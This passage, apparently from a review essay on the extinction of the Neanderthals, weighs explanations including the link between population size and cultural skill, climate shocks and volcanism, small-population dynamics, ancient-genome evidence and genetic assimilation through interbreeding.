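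| Learners in the pool | Easy skill (α = 4) | Hard skill (α = 7) | Very hard skill (α = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.18 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 1,000 | +3.48 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 5,000 | +5.09 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

Small groups can therefore keep improving simple tools while losing complicated ones. The loss eventually stops, because people switch to a simpler version of the tool that they can copy well enough.

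Reaching the threshold of 616 learners would take a lot of land. Henrich estimated that about one Tasmanian in five counted as a learner of any one skill, after leaving out children, older people and the opposite sex, so 616 learners would require a population of about 3,100. If they lived in bands of 25 to 50, each using 2,500 km², they would occupy 154,000 to 308,000 km², roughly a quarter to a little over half the area of France. Skills would have had to spread much farther than Neanderthals usually moved stone.

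However, nobody has measured α or β for any Ice Age skill, and the threshold is very sensitive to both. Raising α from 7 to 8 increases the threshold from 616 to about 1,670. The model shows how isolation could make people lose skills, but we can't use it to determine whether Neanderthal groups were too small to keep any particular skill.

In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the idea to a landscape of many groups. Learners in their simulation first copy a parent and may then improve by copying someone more skilled. Skills accumulated when the population was denser and when people moved more between groups. Powell's team used DNA from living people to estimate when other parts of the world reached the population density that Europe had at the start of the Aurignacian. In some regions the date roughly matched the appearance of complex tools and ornaments, but in much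 of Asia it did not.

### The dispute over population size

Critics dispute both the assumptions and the evidence. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the effect of population size disappears if people learn only from their parents or if everyone copies whatever is most common. People who become worse at a skill can also practise more, or keep using their nets and accept a smaller catch.

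The critics also dispute the case of Tasmania. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is much harder.

Their broadest evidence comes from eight studies that compared population size with other possible influences on toolkits. Only two found that population size mattered. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found richer and more complex toolkits among the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. The other study covered island peoples who fished and farmed. We can't infer much about Ice Age hunters from either result. Four of the other six studies linked complex tools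 only to environmental risks.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. Henrich's original paper had already included learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a fraction *p* of the time, the whole equation is multiplied by *p*, which slows change but doesn't move the threshold. With *p* at 0.1, the isolated group of 100 would lose 0.18 units per generation instead of 1.82. The effect vanishes only if *p* is zero, and field studies suggest that it isn't. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as their parents.

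The reply also argues that the right measure is the number of people who share information, not a head count. A small group with many contacts may belong to a very large network. Estimates of population size from DNA can also mislead. When groups mix less, the population as a whole keeps more genetic diversity and so looks larger, but its members have fewer people to learn from.

The reply is convincing on the mathematics but weaker on the evidence. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian case for another paper. Their point about head counts also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would have to measure contact between groups, which is difficult even among living people. More contact may not always help, either. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that the effect depends on the shape of the network and on how researchers define effective size.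 Networks in which a few people have most of the connections tend to act like smaller populations.

### How a small group could displace a larger one

Henrich's model contains only one population. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the Lotka–Volterra competition equations. In their model, a group's level of culture and its population size affect each other. A small group of modern humans with a higher level of culture could drive a larger Neanderthal population to extinction, even if the two were equally intelligent.

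This happens through feedback. Better skills let the newcomers take more of the food, so their numbers grow, and the larger population supports still better skills. The Neanderthals are left with less food, so their population shrinks and then loses skills.

Gilpin and colleagues found that the newcomers were more likely to win if the gap in culture made each of them a stronger competitor. Their chances also improved if populations grew faster than culture changed. This makes sense for migrants who are at first too few to maintain their skills. A group of 500 that grows by 1% a year reaches 5,000 in about 230 years, and its skills have to last until then. The early settlers of Bacho Kiro and Ranis may have been groups that failed to grow in time.

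The model assumes an initial difference in culture, so it doesn't explain where the difference came from. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) also leaves open why the Neanderthals didn't copy the newcomers, which would have narrowed the gap and weakened the feedback. Perhaps they rarely saw the newcomers at work, or the skills took years of teaching. If Neanderthals made the Châtelperronian tools, they may have copied some things.

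### Division of labour, trade and weapons

Modern humans may also have gained an advantage by organising work better. In 2006 the archaeologists Steven Kuhn and Mary Stiner proposed that modern humans divided tasks by sex and age more than Neanderthals did. In recent foraging societies, many women and children spend their time catching small game, processing seeds and making elaborate clothing. Neanderthal sites show few signs of this work and contain mainly the bones of large animals. Kuhn and Stiner inferred that Neanderthal women and older children helped to hunt big game, which would have exposed mothers to injury and left a band with less to eat when the hunt failed.

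The evidence on the division of labor is indirect, since plant foods and clothing rarely survive. Scratches on the front teeth of Neanderthals from Spain, France and Belgium differ between men and women, which suggests that the sexes divided at least some tasks.

The economist Richard Horan and his colleagues made a related argument about trade in 2005. Suppose a good hunter can bring home 10 kilograms of meat in a day and a poor hunter 2, and either could make one garment in that time instead. If both spend half the day on each task, they get 6 kilograms of meat and one garment. If the good hunter only hunts and the poor hunter only sews, they get 10 kilograms and one garment. In the economists' model, gains like these allow modern humans to outcompete Neanderthals even if Neanderthals are the better hunters. But the economists assumed that only modern humans traded, and shells found far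 from the sea are weak evidence of that.

Specialists also need a network. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing skills among specialists can give a population more kinds of tools but makes the skills easier to lose. If only two people in a band can make a good bow, both may die in one bad winter, and the band will lose the craft unless it can relearn it from allies.

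Bows and spear-throwers let hunters strike from a safer distance, but they are hard to make well. Henrich describes the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood. At Grotte Mandrin in southern France, researchers identified tiny stone points about 54,000 years old as modern human arrowheads. They relied on the points' size and damage because no bow or arrow shaft survives from that time. Neanderthals later lived in the cave again, so even if the modern humans had bows, that wasn't enough for them to keep the valley.

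A lack of bows is also weak evidence about intelligence. Henrich and colleagues point out that Aboriginal Australians never invented the bow in 50,000 years, while people in prehistoric Texas got it from their neighbours.

### Whether networks caused large numbers or followed from them

Contact between bands becomes easier as a population grows. If four times as many bands live in the same area, neighbouring bands are half as far apart. Weak networks could therefore have resulted from small Neanderthal numbers, and *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* suggests that small numbers alone might have caused the extinction.

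Networks can also increase population size. In the simulations in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, people who meet combine their separate inventions into new ones. Some of these raise the carrying capacity, and the larger population then invents more. People at Sunghir found unrelated partners despite an effective population size of a few hundred, which suggests that wide networks do not need a large population to begin with.

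If wider networks came before population growth, shells and stone from distant sources should become common at modern human sites before the sites themselves become numerous. The dates are rarely precise enough to show this order, because the whole feedback between population growth and improving skills could have taken only a few centuries.

In the simulations by Vidal-Cordasco's team, modern human populations were at most 25% denser than Neanderthal ones. That difference would bring neighbouring bands only about 11% closer together. In Henrich's equation, it would add 0.22 units of skill per generation, compared with 2.30 for joining ten isolated bands into one pool. If the density figure is about right, higher density alone would not have given modern humans much better networks or skills. A large difference in contact would have needed another cause, such as a custom of marrying into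 distant bands.

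## The case for climate and shrinking Neanderthal populations

Neanderthals may have been too few and too scattered to last, with or without modern humans nearby. They had left Cantabria by about 45,000 years ago, when modern humans had barely reached central Europe. In the Altai Mountains, one Neanderthal population disappeared between about 110,000 and 70,000 years ago, and Neanderthals from the west replaced it. Massilani and colleagues found no sign that the two populations mixed, perhaps because the earlier one had died out before the newcomers arrived.

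If local groups often died out like this, Neanderthals survived only because neighbours resettled the empty land. Once too few neighbours were left to resettle it, Neanderthals would eventually have died out, and modern humans could have moved into a nearly empty continent without competing with anyone. This could be true only if conditions between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago were bad enough to empty whole regions and the surviving groups were too small to recover.

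### Abrupt cold phases

Greenland's ice cores show about 25 abrupt warmings during the last ice age. Each time, temperatures there rose by roughly 8 to 16°C within decades, fell slowly over centuries and then dropped sharply into a *stadial*, a cold phase lasting from centuries to a few thousand years. Changes in the Atlantic currents that carry heat north probably caused these swings.

During some stadials, vast numbers of icebergs broke off the North American ice sheet, in what geologists call Heinrich events. As the icebergs melted, they dropped rock fragments on the seabed as far away as Iberia. The meltwater made the surface water of the North Atlantic less salty and so less likely to sink, which weakened the currents further. In southern Europe, forest and wooded steppe grew in the warm phases and open steppe spread in the stadials, most of all during Heinrich events, according to *High-resolution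 ecosystem changes pacing the millennial climate variability*. Hunters who ambushed deer among trees would have lost their cover and much of their prey.

Researchers link the Neanderthals' extinction to Heinrich event 4 more often than to any other Heinrich event. It began about 40,000 years ago. Higham and colleagues put the end of the Mousterian between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago, so the event could have wiped out the last groups but came too late to have started the decline.

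In *Impact of climate change on the transition of Neanderthals to modern humans in Europe* (2018), Michael Staubwasser and colleagues looked for earlier cold phases in stalagmites from two Romanian caves. Stalagmites grow in layers that researchers can date with uranium, and the mix of oxygen and carbon isotopes in each layer depends on the temperature and vegetation above the cave. The team found two severe cold, dry phases, from 44,300 to 43,300 and from 40,800 to 40,200 years ago.

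They then compared these phases with cave layers that contain few or no tools. Along the middle and upper Danube, nearly empty layers from the earlier cold phase lie beneath the first Aurignacian. In most of the area where people made Châtelperronian tools, the empty layers match the later cold phase. In parts of northern Spain, they match a cold period between the two. Staubwasser's team concluded that cold emptied one region after another, and that modern humans, who were better suited to open steppe, resettled them.

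This would explain why Neanderthals disappeared at different times in different regions and why Neanderthal and modern human layers rarely alternate. *Did climate determine Late Pleistocene settlement dynamics in the Ach Valley* (Rhodes, Starkovich and Conard, 2019) reports that the two groups used Hohle Fels cave in southwestern Germany with little or no overlap.

But the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Stadials took up more than half of the period between 44,300 and 40,200 years ago, so a disappearance at a random date in that period would probably fall in one. Many radiocarbon dates also have margins of several hundred years, about as long as the later cold phase. On the upper Danube, the regional tool traditions seem to overlap by at least 3,300 years, which is hard to reconcile with an empty region. Staubwasser's explanation also requires a modern human advantage, since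 it assumes that modern humans coped better with steppe.

### Less food in Iberia

Iberia is a good place to separate the effects of climate from those of competition, because modern humans reached much of it late. Marco Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues estimated the food supply there in *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* (2022). After checking their method against present-day ecosystems, they simulated plant growth from 50,000 to 30,000 years ago and used the results to calculate how many large herbivores the land could feed.

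In the Atlantic north, the amount of meat available to hunters fell significantly around the time Neanderthals disappeared, and the land could feed more herbivores again when modern humans arrived. The two groups don't seem to have overlapped there at all, so hunger explains the Neanderthals' disappearance better than competition does. Neanderthals lasted longest in the Mediterranean region, which had the most stable conditions and, during cold periods (stadials), the most medium-sized and fairly large prey.

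Neanderthals also left the dry interior of Spain about 42,000 years ago, according to *Climate deteriorations and Neanderthal demise in interior Iberia*. Wind-blown dust in the upper Tagus basin shows that the area was then in one of its two driest periods of the last ice age, and archaeological finds suggest that modern humans played no part in the departure. But this dry period does not clearly match any of the northern cold phases, or stadials, so they may not have caused it.

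Researchers at the University of Cologne simulated Neanderthal and modern human populations in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, published in December 2025. In their model, climate changes determine how many people each part of Iberia can support, and the two groups grow, spread and shrink accordingly. Because nobody knows the starting numbers or exactly when modern humans arrived, the team ran the model many times with different values. In most runs the two groups never met. They formed a mixed population in only about 1% of runs, usually in the northwest, where modern humans could arrive before the Neanderthals collapsed.

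The model makes it plausible that Neanderthals died out before contact, but their sensitivity to cold in the model is partly an assumption. If Zilhão is right that Neanderthals survived in Murcia until about 37,000 years ago, they died out too early in most of the model's runs.

### A volcanic eruption and a weak magnetic field

About 40,000 years ago, the Campi Flegrei volcano near Naples had Europe's largest eruption of the past 200,000 years. Geologists call its main deposit the *Campanian Ignimbrite*. Argon dating first put the eruption at about 39,280 years ago, and a later, more precise study revised the date to about 39,850. The volcano expelled roughly 180 to 265 km³ of magma, some 40 times as much as Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, and its ash fell as far away as Russia.

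The eruption happened close to the time when Heinrich event 4 began and the Neanderthals disappeared, so several researchers suspected a connection. In 2010 Liubov Golovanova and her colleagues, who had found volcanic ash at Mezmaiskaya Cave in the Caucasus, proposed that eruptions had wiped out the Neanderthals there and across much of Europe.

Benjamin Black, Ryan Neely and Michael Manga modelled the eruption's effect on climate in *Campanian Ignimbrite volcanism, climate, and the final decline of the Neanderthals* (2015). Large eruptions cool the Earth mainly through sulphur dioxide, which turns into droplets that reflect sunlight. How much the eruption released is uncertain, so the team simulated releases of 50 million and 200 million tonnes, about 3 and 12 times Pinatubo's, under ice-age conditions.

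The worst of the cooling and acid rain lasted one or two years. Western Europe cooled by about 2 to 4°C in the first year, and the most intense cooling was farther east, away from the main Neanderthal populations. Black and his colleagues concluded that the eruption couldn't have caused the extinction by itself, though it could have harmed groups that were already struggling. Some bands might have starved over two winters, but Neanderthals lived from Portugal to the Caucasus, so some would probably have survived.

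The ash offers a more direct test. It settled everywhere within days or weeks, so any cave layers that contain it date from the same moment, which is far more precise than radiocarbon. For *Volcanic ash layers illuminate the resilience of Neanderthals and early modern humans to natural hazards* (2012), John Lowe and colleagues extracted microscopic glass grains from the sediment of archaeological sites in Greece, the Balkans and Libya, and matched their chemistry to the eruption.

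The change from Neanderthal tool traditions to those of modern humans appears in layers beneath the ash, so it began before the eruption. Lowe's team inferred that modern humans were a greater threat to Neanderthals than natural disasters were. Their evidence rules out the eruption as the start of the change at these sites, but it doesn't show what started it. It is also of little use for France or Iberia, because the wind carried most of the ash east. In France and Belgium, though, the youngest directly dated Neanderthals probably died several centuries before the eruption.

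The claim about the Earth's magnetic field is weaker still. During the Laschamps event, around 42,000 to 41,000 years ago, the field briefly reversed and its strength fell to less than a tenth of today's. In 2021 Alan Cooper, Chris Turney and colleagues argued that the resulting increase in radiation damaged the ozone layer, changed the climate and contributed to extinctions, including that of the Neanderthals. But Greenland's ice cores show no unusual climate change at that time. Modern humans lived through the same event, and Neanderthals had survived an earlier weakening of the field about 120,000 years ago.

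### How small populations die out

A harsh climate is more dangerous to a small population. Close relatives often carry the same harmful variants, most of which do little damage unless a child inherits a copy from both parents. Geneticists measure a person's load of these variants in *lethal equivalents*. One lethal equivalent is a set of variants that would kill one person, on average, if that person had two copies of each. Estimates for living people range from 0.58 to 3.2 per person.

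A child of half-siblings inherits two copies of the same ancestral DNA across about an eighth of the genome. Only half of a parent's lethal equivalents lie on any one set of chromosomes, so at the high estimate of 3.2, the child has on average 3.2 ÷ 2 ÷ 8 = 0.2 lethal equivalents in double copy. That would kill about 18% of such children, compared with under 4% at the low estimate. Researchers found 17 congenital anomalies in the bones of a group of 13 Neanderthals from Spain's El Sidrón cave, and *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* treats these anomalies as evidence that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

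Small populations also accumulate slightly harmful mutations. Natural selection reliably removes a variant only if it reduces the number of surviving children by more than about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the effective population size. With an effective size of 3,000, chance almost entirely determines whether a variant that reduces that number by less than about 0.017% spreads or disappears. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated in 2016 that Neanderthals were at least 40% less fit than modern humans for genetic reasons. This figure is relative to modern humans, not to the number of children Neanderthals needed to replace themselves. If Neanderthal couples had raised 40% fewer children than that, a population of 10,000 would have died out in about 18 generations, but Neanderthals lasted for hundreds of thousands of years.

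Two further dangers do not depend on genes. The first, which ecologists call an *Allee effect*, is that people in a thinly spread population may struggle to find partners, hunting companions or help with children, and so have fewer children as their numbers fall. The second is chance, since a band that has six boys in a row may have no mothers in the next generation. In a population of 10,000, such runs of luck cancel out.

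*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen and colleagues, 2019) examines these dangers with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. The researchers gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of living hunter-gatherers and left out modern humans. They started with populations of 50 to 5,000 and ran each setting ten times, for 10,000 simulated years per run.

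Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. The Allee effect was much more dangerous. The team modelled the share of women who give birth in a year as

*E* = *p* × *N*/(*N* + *A*)

where *p* is the share in a large population, *N* is the number of people and *A* is the strength of the effect. They set *p* at one third, so each woman has a child every three years. In a population of 1,000, every run ended in extinction once *A* reached 301, which lengthens the interval between births to about four years. At an *A* of 200, with an interval of 3.6 years, at least one run in ten ended in extinction. Intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the change needed was not extreme.

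But those hunter-gatherers have not died out. Groups with birth intervals of four years or more must have lower death rates than the simulated Neanderthals, so the result depends heavily on the assumed death rates. Nobody has measured *A* for any human population either. The effect is also hard to believe in a large population. In the paper's matrix calculation, 70,000 Neanderthals would have declined with a birth interval of 3.84 years, which requires an *A* of about 19,600. The same *A* in a population of 1,000 would mean one child per woman every 62 years. The Allee effect therefore threatens Neanderthals only if they lived in many small populations that rarely met.

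Anna Degioanni and colleagues looked instead for the smallest change in births or deaths that could have caused the extinction. *Living on the edge* (2019) counts the population as extinct once it falls below 5,000. They calculate that a 0.4% drop in the survival of the youngest children would have led to extinction in 10,000 years, and that a drop of less than 1.5% would have done so in under 2,000 years. Extinction would also have taken 10,000 years if births to women under 20 had fallen by 2.7%, and about 4,000 years if they had fallen by 8%.

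Changes this small can wipe out a population only if it has no surplus growth to offset them and never recovers. But when some people die, the rest have more game, and more of their children usually survive. A cause this slight would also leave no trace in the ground, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether hunger, cold or competition was responsible.

### What the genomes show

If isolation and inbreeding destroyed the Neanderthals, their DNA should contain evidence of both. When parents share recent ancestors, their child has long stretches of DNA where the two copies of the genome match. Massilani and colleagues measured these stretches in the best-preserved genomes.

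| Individual | Approximate age in years | Share of genome in matching stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthal man, Denisova Cave | 110,000 | 24% |
| Neanderthal woman, Denisova Cave | 120,000 | 20% |
| Neanderthal woman, Chagyrskaya Cave, Altai | 80,000 | 20% |
| Neanderthal woman, Vindija Cave, Croatia | 50,000 | 14% |
| Denisovan girl, Denisova Cave | 65,000 | 4% |
| Three prehistoric modern humans | 45,000 to 7,000 | 1–6% |

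The parents of the woman from Denisova Cave were as closely related as half-siblings, according to *Where did the Neanderthals go?*. She inherited matching stretches of DNA from both parents across 20% of her genome, compared with about 12.5% expected for a child of half-siblings who shared no other ancestry. The difference suggests that her more distant ancestors were also related to each other, as they would be in a population that had been small for a long time.

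*Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* (Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2022) estimates the size of a Neanderthal community from DNA found in Chagyrskaya Cave. The remains came from 11 people, including a father and his teenage daughter. In all eight whose DNA was good enough to test, the copies inherited from each parent matched over many stretches, about as many as in mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20. The data best fitted a community of 20 in which at least 60% of the women had come from elsewhere. However, a community of 300 in which a few men fathered most of the children fitted nearly as well.

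The date of this community is also uncertain. Sediments and bison bones suggest 59,000 to 51,000 years ago, while the woman's DNA suggests nearly 80,000. These people lived at the eastern edge of the Neanderthal range, where groups may always have been smallest.

Farther west, the Neanderthal nicknamed Thorin lived at Grotte Mandrin in southern France between about 50,000 and 42,000 years ago, according to Science News' *Ancient DNA unveils a previously unknown line of Neandertals*. *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals* (2024) reports that he came from a small group whose lineage had been genetically isolated for some 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions. If Neanderthals avoided their neighbours for that long, a shrinking group could not have relied on nearby groups for partners.

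The anthropologist John Hawks rejects this reading in *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*. Thorin's lineage and that of the Croatian Neanderthals could have lived far apart for most of that time and become neighbours only when one of them expanded. Thorin had about 100 million DNA letters in long matching stretches, compared with more than 300 million in the woman from Denisova Cave. Hawks compares Thorin's total to that of living people from societies where cousins often marry. His explanation is simpler because it doesn't require two neighbouring groups to go almost 2,000 generations without mixing.

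In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compared 59 mitochondrial DNA sequences. Twenty of the 22 late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one maternal lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from the preceding cold period cluster in southwestern France. The team concluded that one group survived there and its descendants spread across Europe, replacing almost all the older lineages.

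They also estimated how the population's size changed later. Two people in a small population usually share a recent ancestor, so the spacing of branches in the family tree gives a rough measure of population size. By this measure, the Neanderthal population declined sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached a minimum about 42,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, who led the research, suggests in the University of Tübingen's *Europe's Late Neanderthals descended from a single population* (2026) that low genetic diversity may have contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

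Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied nuclear DNA, which comes from far more ancestors than mitochondrial DNA does. Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026) reports that their 27 Neanderthal remains, mostly from Belgium's Meuse Basin, include at least 11 people who lived less than 52,500 years ago. Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* (2026) reports that the team found almost no inbreeding, even between first cousins. The team also found that the well-preserved genome from Goyet was no less diverse than those of earlier Neanderthals, and that the people belonged to a large network of connected groups. Massilani and colleagues likewise found almost no genetic difference between the Goyet and Croatian Neanderthals, who lived about 1,000 kilometres apart.

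Both studies could be right. All late Neanderthals could descend from one small group that survived 65,000 years ago and still have had plenty of partners who weren't close relatives 20,000 years later. The Goyet individual lived about 45,000 years ago, just before the decline Fotiadou's team inferred. Even a severe decline would barely have affected genetic diversity at first. If the effective size had dropped to 1,000, the population would have lost only about 4% of its variation in 2,500 years.

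The decline is less certain than the shared lineage because it is inferred from a single small piece of DNA. If many samples come from one cave, their recent shared ancestry can also be mistaken for a population decline across the continent. Many of the late sequences come from Goyet, but they are almost as varied as those from the rest of Europe.

The Meuse evidence is more informative about inbreeding. Neanderthals there were still finding partners outside their families within a few thousand years of their extinction, so neither inbreeding nor a shortage of partners seems to have been destroying them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The last Neanderthals in northwestern Europe had greater genetic diversity* (2026), Ana Marín-Arroyo cautions that other regions may have been different. Iberia and Italy are the obvious places to check, but DNA survives poorly in their warmer ground.

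### Why earlier cold phases did not kill them

Neanderthals had already survived many cold phases, including two earlier Heinrich events about 60,000 and 48,000 years ago. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the area with a suitable climate for them was about the same when they died out as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago. If that much habitat was enough three times before, its size alone can't explain the extinction.

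One answer is that Neanderthals had already suffered a long run of losses before the last cold phases. The same study finds that their habitat had been shrinking gradually since the warm period about 120,000 years ago and never regained its old extent between cold phases. Posth similarly says in Live Science's *Major disruption in Neanderthal history* that the last of several glaciations proved harsh. But Neanderthals could still recover, since by about 50,000 years ago they had spread from their French refuge across most of western Eurasia again.

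Vaesen and colleagues suggest that Neanderthals died out through bad luck instead. A population can survive a danger many times and then die out the next time it occurs. If each severe cold phase had a 10% chance of killing all Neanderthals, they would have had a 35% chance of surviving ten in a row, and their extinction in the eleventh would need no special cause.

Luck does not explain the timing, however. Neanderthals lasted about 390,000 years and then died out within roughly 7,000 years of modern humans settling in Bulgaria. If they had been equally likely to die out at any time, the chance of it happening in those 7,000 years would have been less than 2%. This calculation exaggerates the coincidence, because the climate was unusually unstable in that period. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if modern humans could settle only where Neanderthals were already disappearing.

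Modern humans could have made matters worse without taking any of the Neanderthals' food. Vaesen's team points out that bands of newcomers living between Neanderthal groups would have cut those groups off from one another, leaving each more exposed to inbreeding, Allee effects and chance. The Meuse genomes show no sign of such isolation, but it could have happened later or in other regions.

Modern humans also occupied land that Neanderthal survivors had once been free to resettle. Vidal-Cordasco's team uses this to explain the difference from earlier cold phases. About 65,000 years ago, Neanderthals had southwestern France to themselves. By the cold phase that began 40,800 years ago, modern humans had been living near the Pyrenees for more than a thousand years.

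## The case for absorption through interbreeding

Modern humans who settled on former Neanderthal land could also have had children with the Neanderthals still living nearby. If enough Neanderthals joined the newcomers' bands, Neanderthal bands would have shrunk even without violence or food shortages. The disappearance of a group through interbreeding with a larger one is called *assimilation*.

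The palaeoanthropologist Fred Smith has argued since the 1980s that modern humans came from Africa and absorbed local archaic people by interbreeding with them as they spread. When he first proposed this, most of his colleagues believed either that modern humans had left Africa and replaced everyone else without interbreeding, or that archaic people across the Old World had evolved into modern ones together. Smith's evidence was that some early modern Europeans had anatomical features, such as a bulge at the back of the skull, that are common in Neanderthals and rare in early modern Africans.

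Smith's model requires only that Neanderthals were fewer than modern humans, not that they were worse at anything. It also made the risky prediction that living people would have some Neanderthal DNA. In 2004 two population geneticists confidently argued the opposite in *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*. Smith was right about the DNA, but it could also have come from a few Neanderthals who joined modern human bands while the rest died out, which *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* calls "leaky replacement". The dispute is therefore over what share of the Neanderthals joined.

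### How geneticists found the interbreeding

The first Neanderthal DNA sequenced was mitochondrial, and it lay outside the range found in living people. Many researchers concluded that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had never interbred. The DNA was weak evidence for this, because a woman's mitochondrial lineage ends if she has only sons, and rare lineages easily disappear by chance.

In 2010 Richard Green, Svante Pääbo and their colleagues assembled a rough Neanderthal genome from three bones from Vindija Cave in Croatia. They checked which of two living people the Neanderthal matched at positions where the two people's DNA differs. Without interbreeding, the Neanderthal should match each person equally often. It matched people from France, China and Papua New Guinea more often than people from Africa, and the team estimated that 1 to 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa came from Neanderthals.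 *A question of scale* reports that they also found at least 13 large stretches of Neanderthal origin in non-Africans.

Neanderthals and non-Africans could also be genetically similar without later interbreeding if the ancestors of both came from the same part of a divided African population. *The Date of Interbreeding between Neandertals and Modern Humans* (Sankararaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2012) tested this explanation by estimating when the shared DNA entered the European population. An African origin would put the date hundreds of thousands of years ago. The estimated date was between 86,000 and 37,000 years ago, after modern humans had begun to leave Africa.

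### How the length of a DNA segment gives a date

The child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has one set of Neanderthal chromosomes and one set of modern human chromosomes. When the child's body makes eggs or sperm, the two sets swap pieces, with about one cut for every 100 million DNA letters. Each later generation adds another round of cuts. After *t* generations, the average Neanderthal segment is about 100 million ÷ *t* letters long. That is 20 million letters after five generations, 1.25 million after 80, and about 56,000 after 1,800, roughly the number of generations since the interbreeding.

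Such short segments are hard to find and measure in living people, and a 10% error in the assumed rate of cutting would shift the date by nearly 5,000 years. Ancient genomes reduce both problems because they come from people who lived much closer to the time of the interbreeding. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* reports that a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia had longer Neanderthal segments than a person from Ust'-Ishim in Siberia, who lived about 45,000 years ago and whose genome was the oldest then known from a modern human. The length of her segments suggests that the interbreeding happened about 70 to 80 generations before she lived. A 10% error in the rate would change that interval by only about 200 years.

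*Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) showed that the Zlatý kůň woman was related to the people of Ranis. The Ranis bones are roughly 45,000 years old, and adding 80 generations dates the interbreeding to about 47,000 years ago, within the paper's published range of 49,000 to 45,000. *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2024) used many more genomes, combining 58 ancient ones with those of 275 living people, according to Popular Archaeology's *A new timeline for Neanderthal interbreeding with modern humans*. It also arrived at a date of about 47,000 years ago, with interbreeding that lasted about 7,000 years.

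The duration of the interbreeding is less certain than its date. The average segment length gives only an average date, and one century of interbreeding can produce nearly the same average as several thousand years. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* examines this problem.

Europeans and East Asians both inherited DNA from this period of interbreeding, so it happened before their ancestors separated. It probably took place in southwestern Asia. The Neanderthals who contributed most of the surviving DNA may therefore have lived far from France and Spain, where archaeologists have studied the Neanderthals' disappearance most closely.

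### A jaw from Romania

Interbreeding also happened later and farther north. A modern human jaw from the Peștera cu Oase cave in Romania, known as Oase 1, is 42,000 to 37,000 years old. *Midfacial Morphology and Neandertal–Modern Human Interbreeding* reports that 6 to 9% of the man's DNA was Neanderthal and that he had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. Anatomists had already suspected Neanderthal ancestry from the shape of the Oase bones.

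His share of Neanderthal DNA fits a Neanderthal ancestor four or five generations back. A great-great-grandparent, four generations back, contributes 6.25% of a person's DNA on average. Older interbreeding would have added the 2 to 3% found in other early modern humans, for a total of 8 to 9%. With an ancestor five generations back, the total would be 5 to 6%. With one six generations back, it would be only about 4%, so he would have needed either to inherit an unusually large share of that ancestor's DNA or to have a second Neanderthal ancestor.

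*Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* describes the people of Bacho Kiro, who, like Oase 1, had recent Neanderthal ancestors, in their case perhaps six or seven generations back. Modern humans in southeastern Europe therefore repeatedly had children with Neanderthals and raised those children. But the groups that absorbed Neanderthals largely disappeared themselves. Oase 1 shows no particular relationship to any later population, and the Bacho Kiro people left no visible trace in living Europeans.

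### The arithmetic of dilution

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* presents the most explicit recent version of Smith's idea. It treats the Neanderthals as many small tribes of constant size. Every 50 to 150 years, a few modern humans join a tribe and replace an equal number of residents. Everyone then mates at random, and nobody's genes give them an advantage. The supply of modern humans never runs out, and no Neanderthals join modern human groups.

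If newcomers make up a fraction *x* of the tribe at each arrival, the Neanderthal share of its DNA after *j* arrivals is

(1 − *x*)^*j*

If newcomers make up two of every 30 breeding adults at each arrival, it takes 77 arrivals before 99% of people have only modern human DNA at any given place in the genome. At one arrival a century, that is 7,700 years. The paper concludes that newcomers making up 0.8 to 8% of a tribe at each arrival could have replaced nearly all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

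Suppose modern humans steadily replace 0.5% of the gene pool in each 25-year generation, which is one newcomer among 200 people. After 10,000 years, or 400 generations, about 13% of the original gene pool is left (0.995^400). After 30,000 years, about 0.2% is left. The table shows how much the result depends on the time available.

| Replaced per generation | Left after 2,000 years | After 7,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 30,000 years |
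|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 67% | 25% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 45% | 6% | 2% | almost none |
| 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.03% | almost none |

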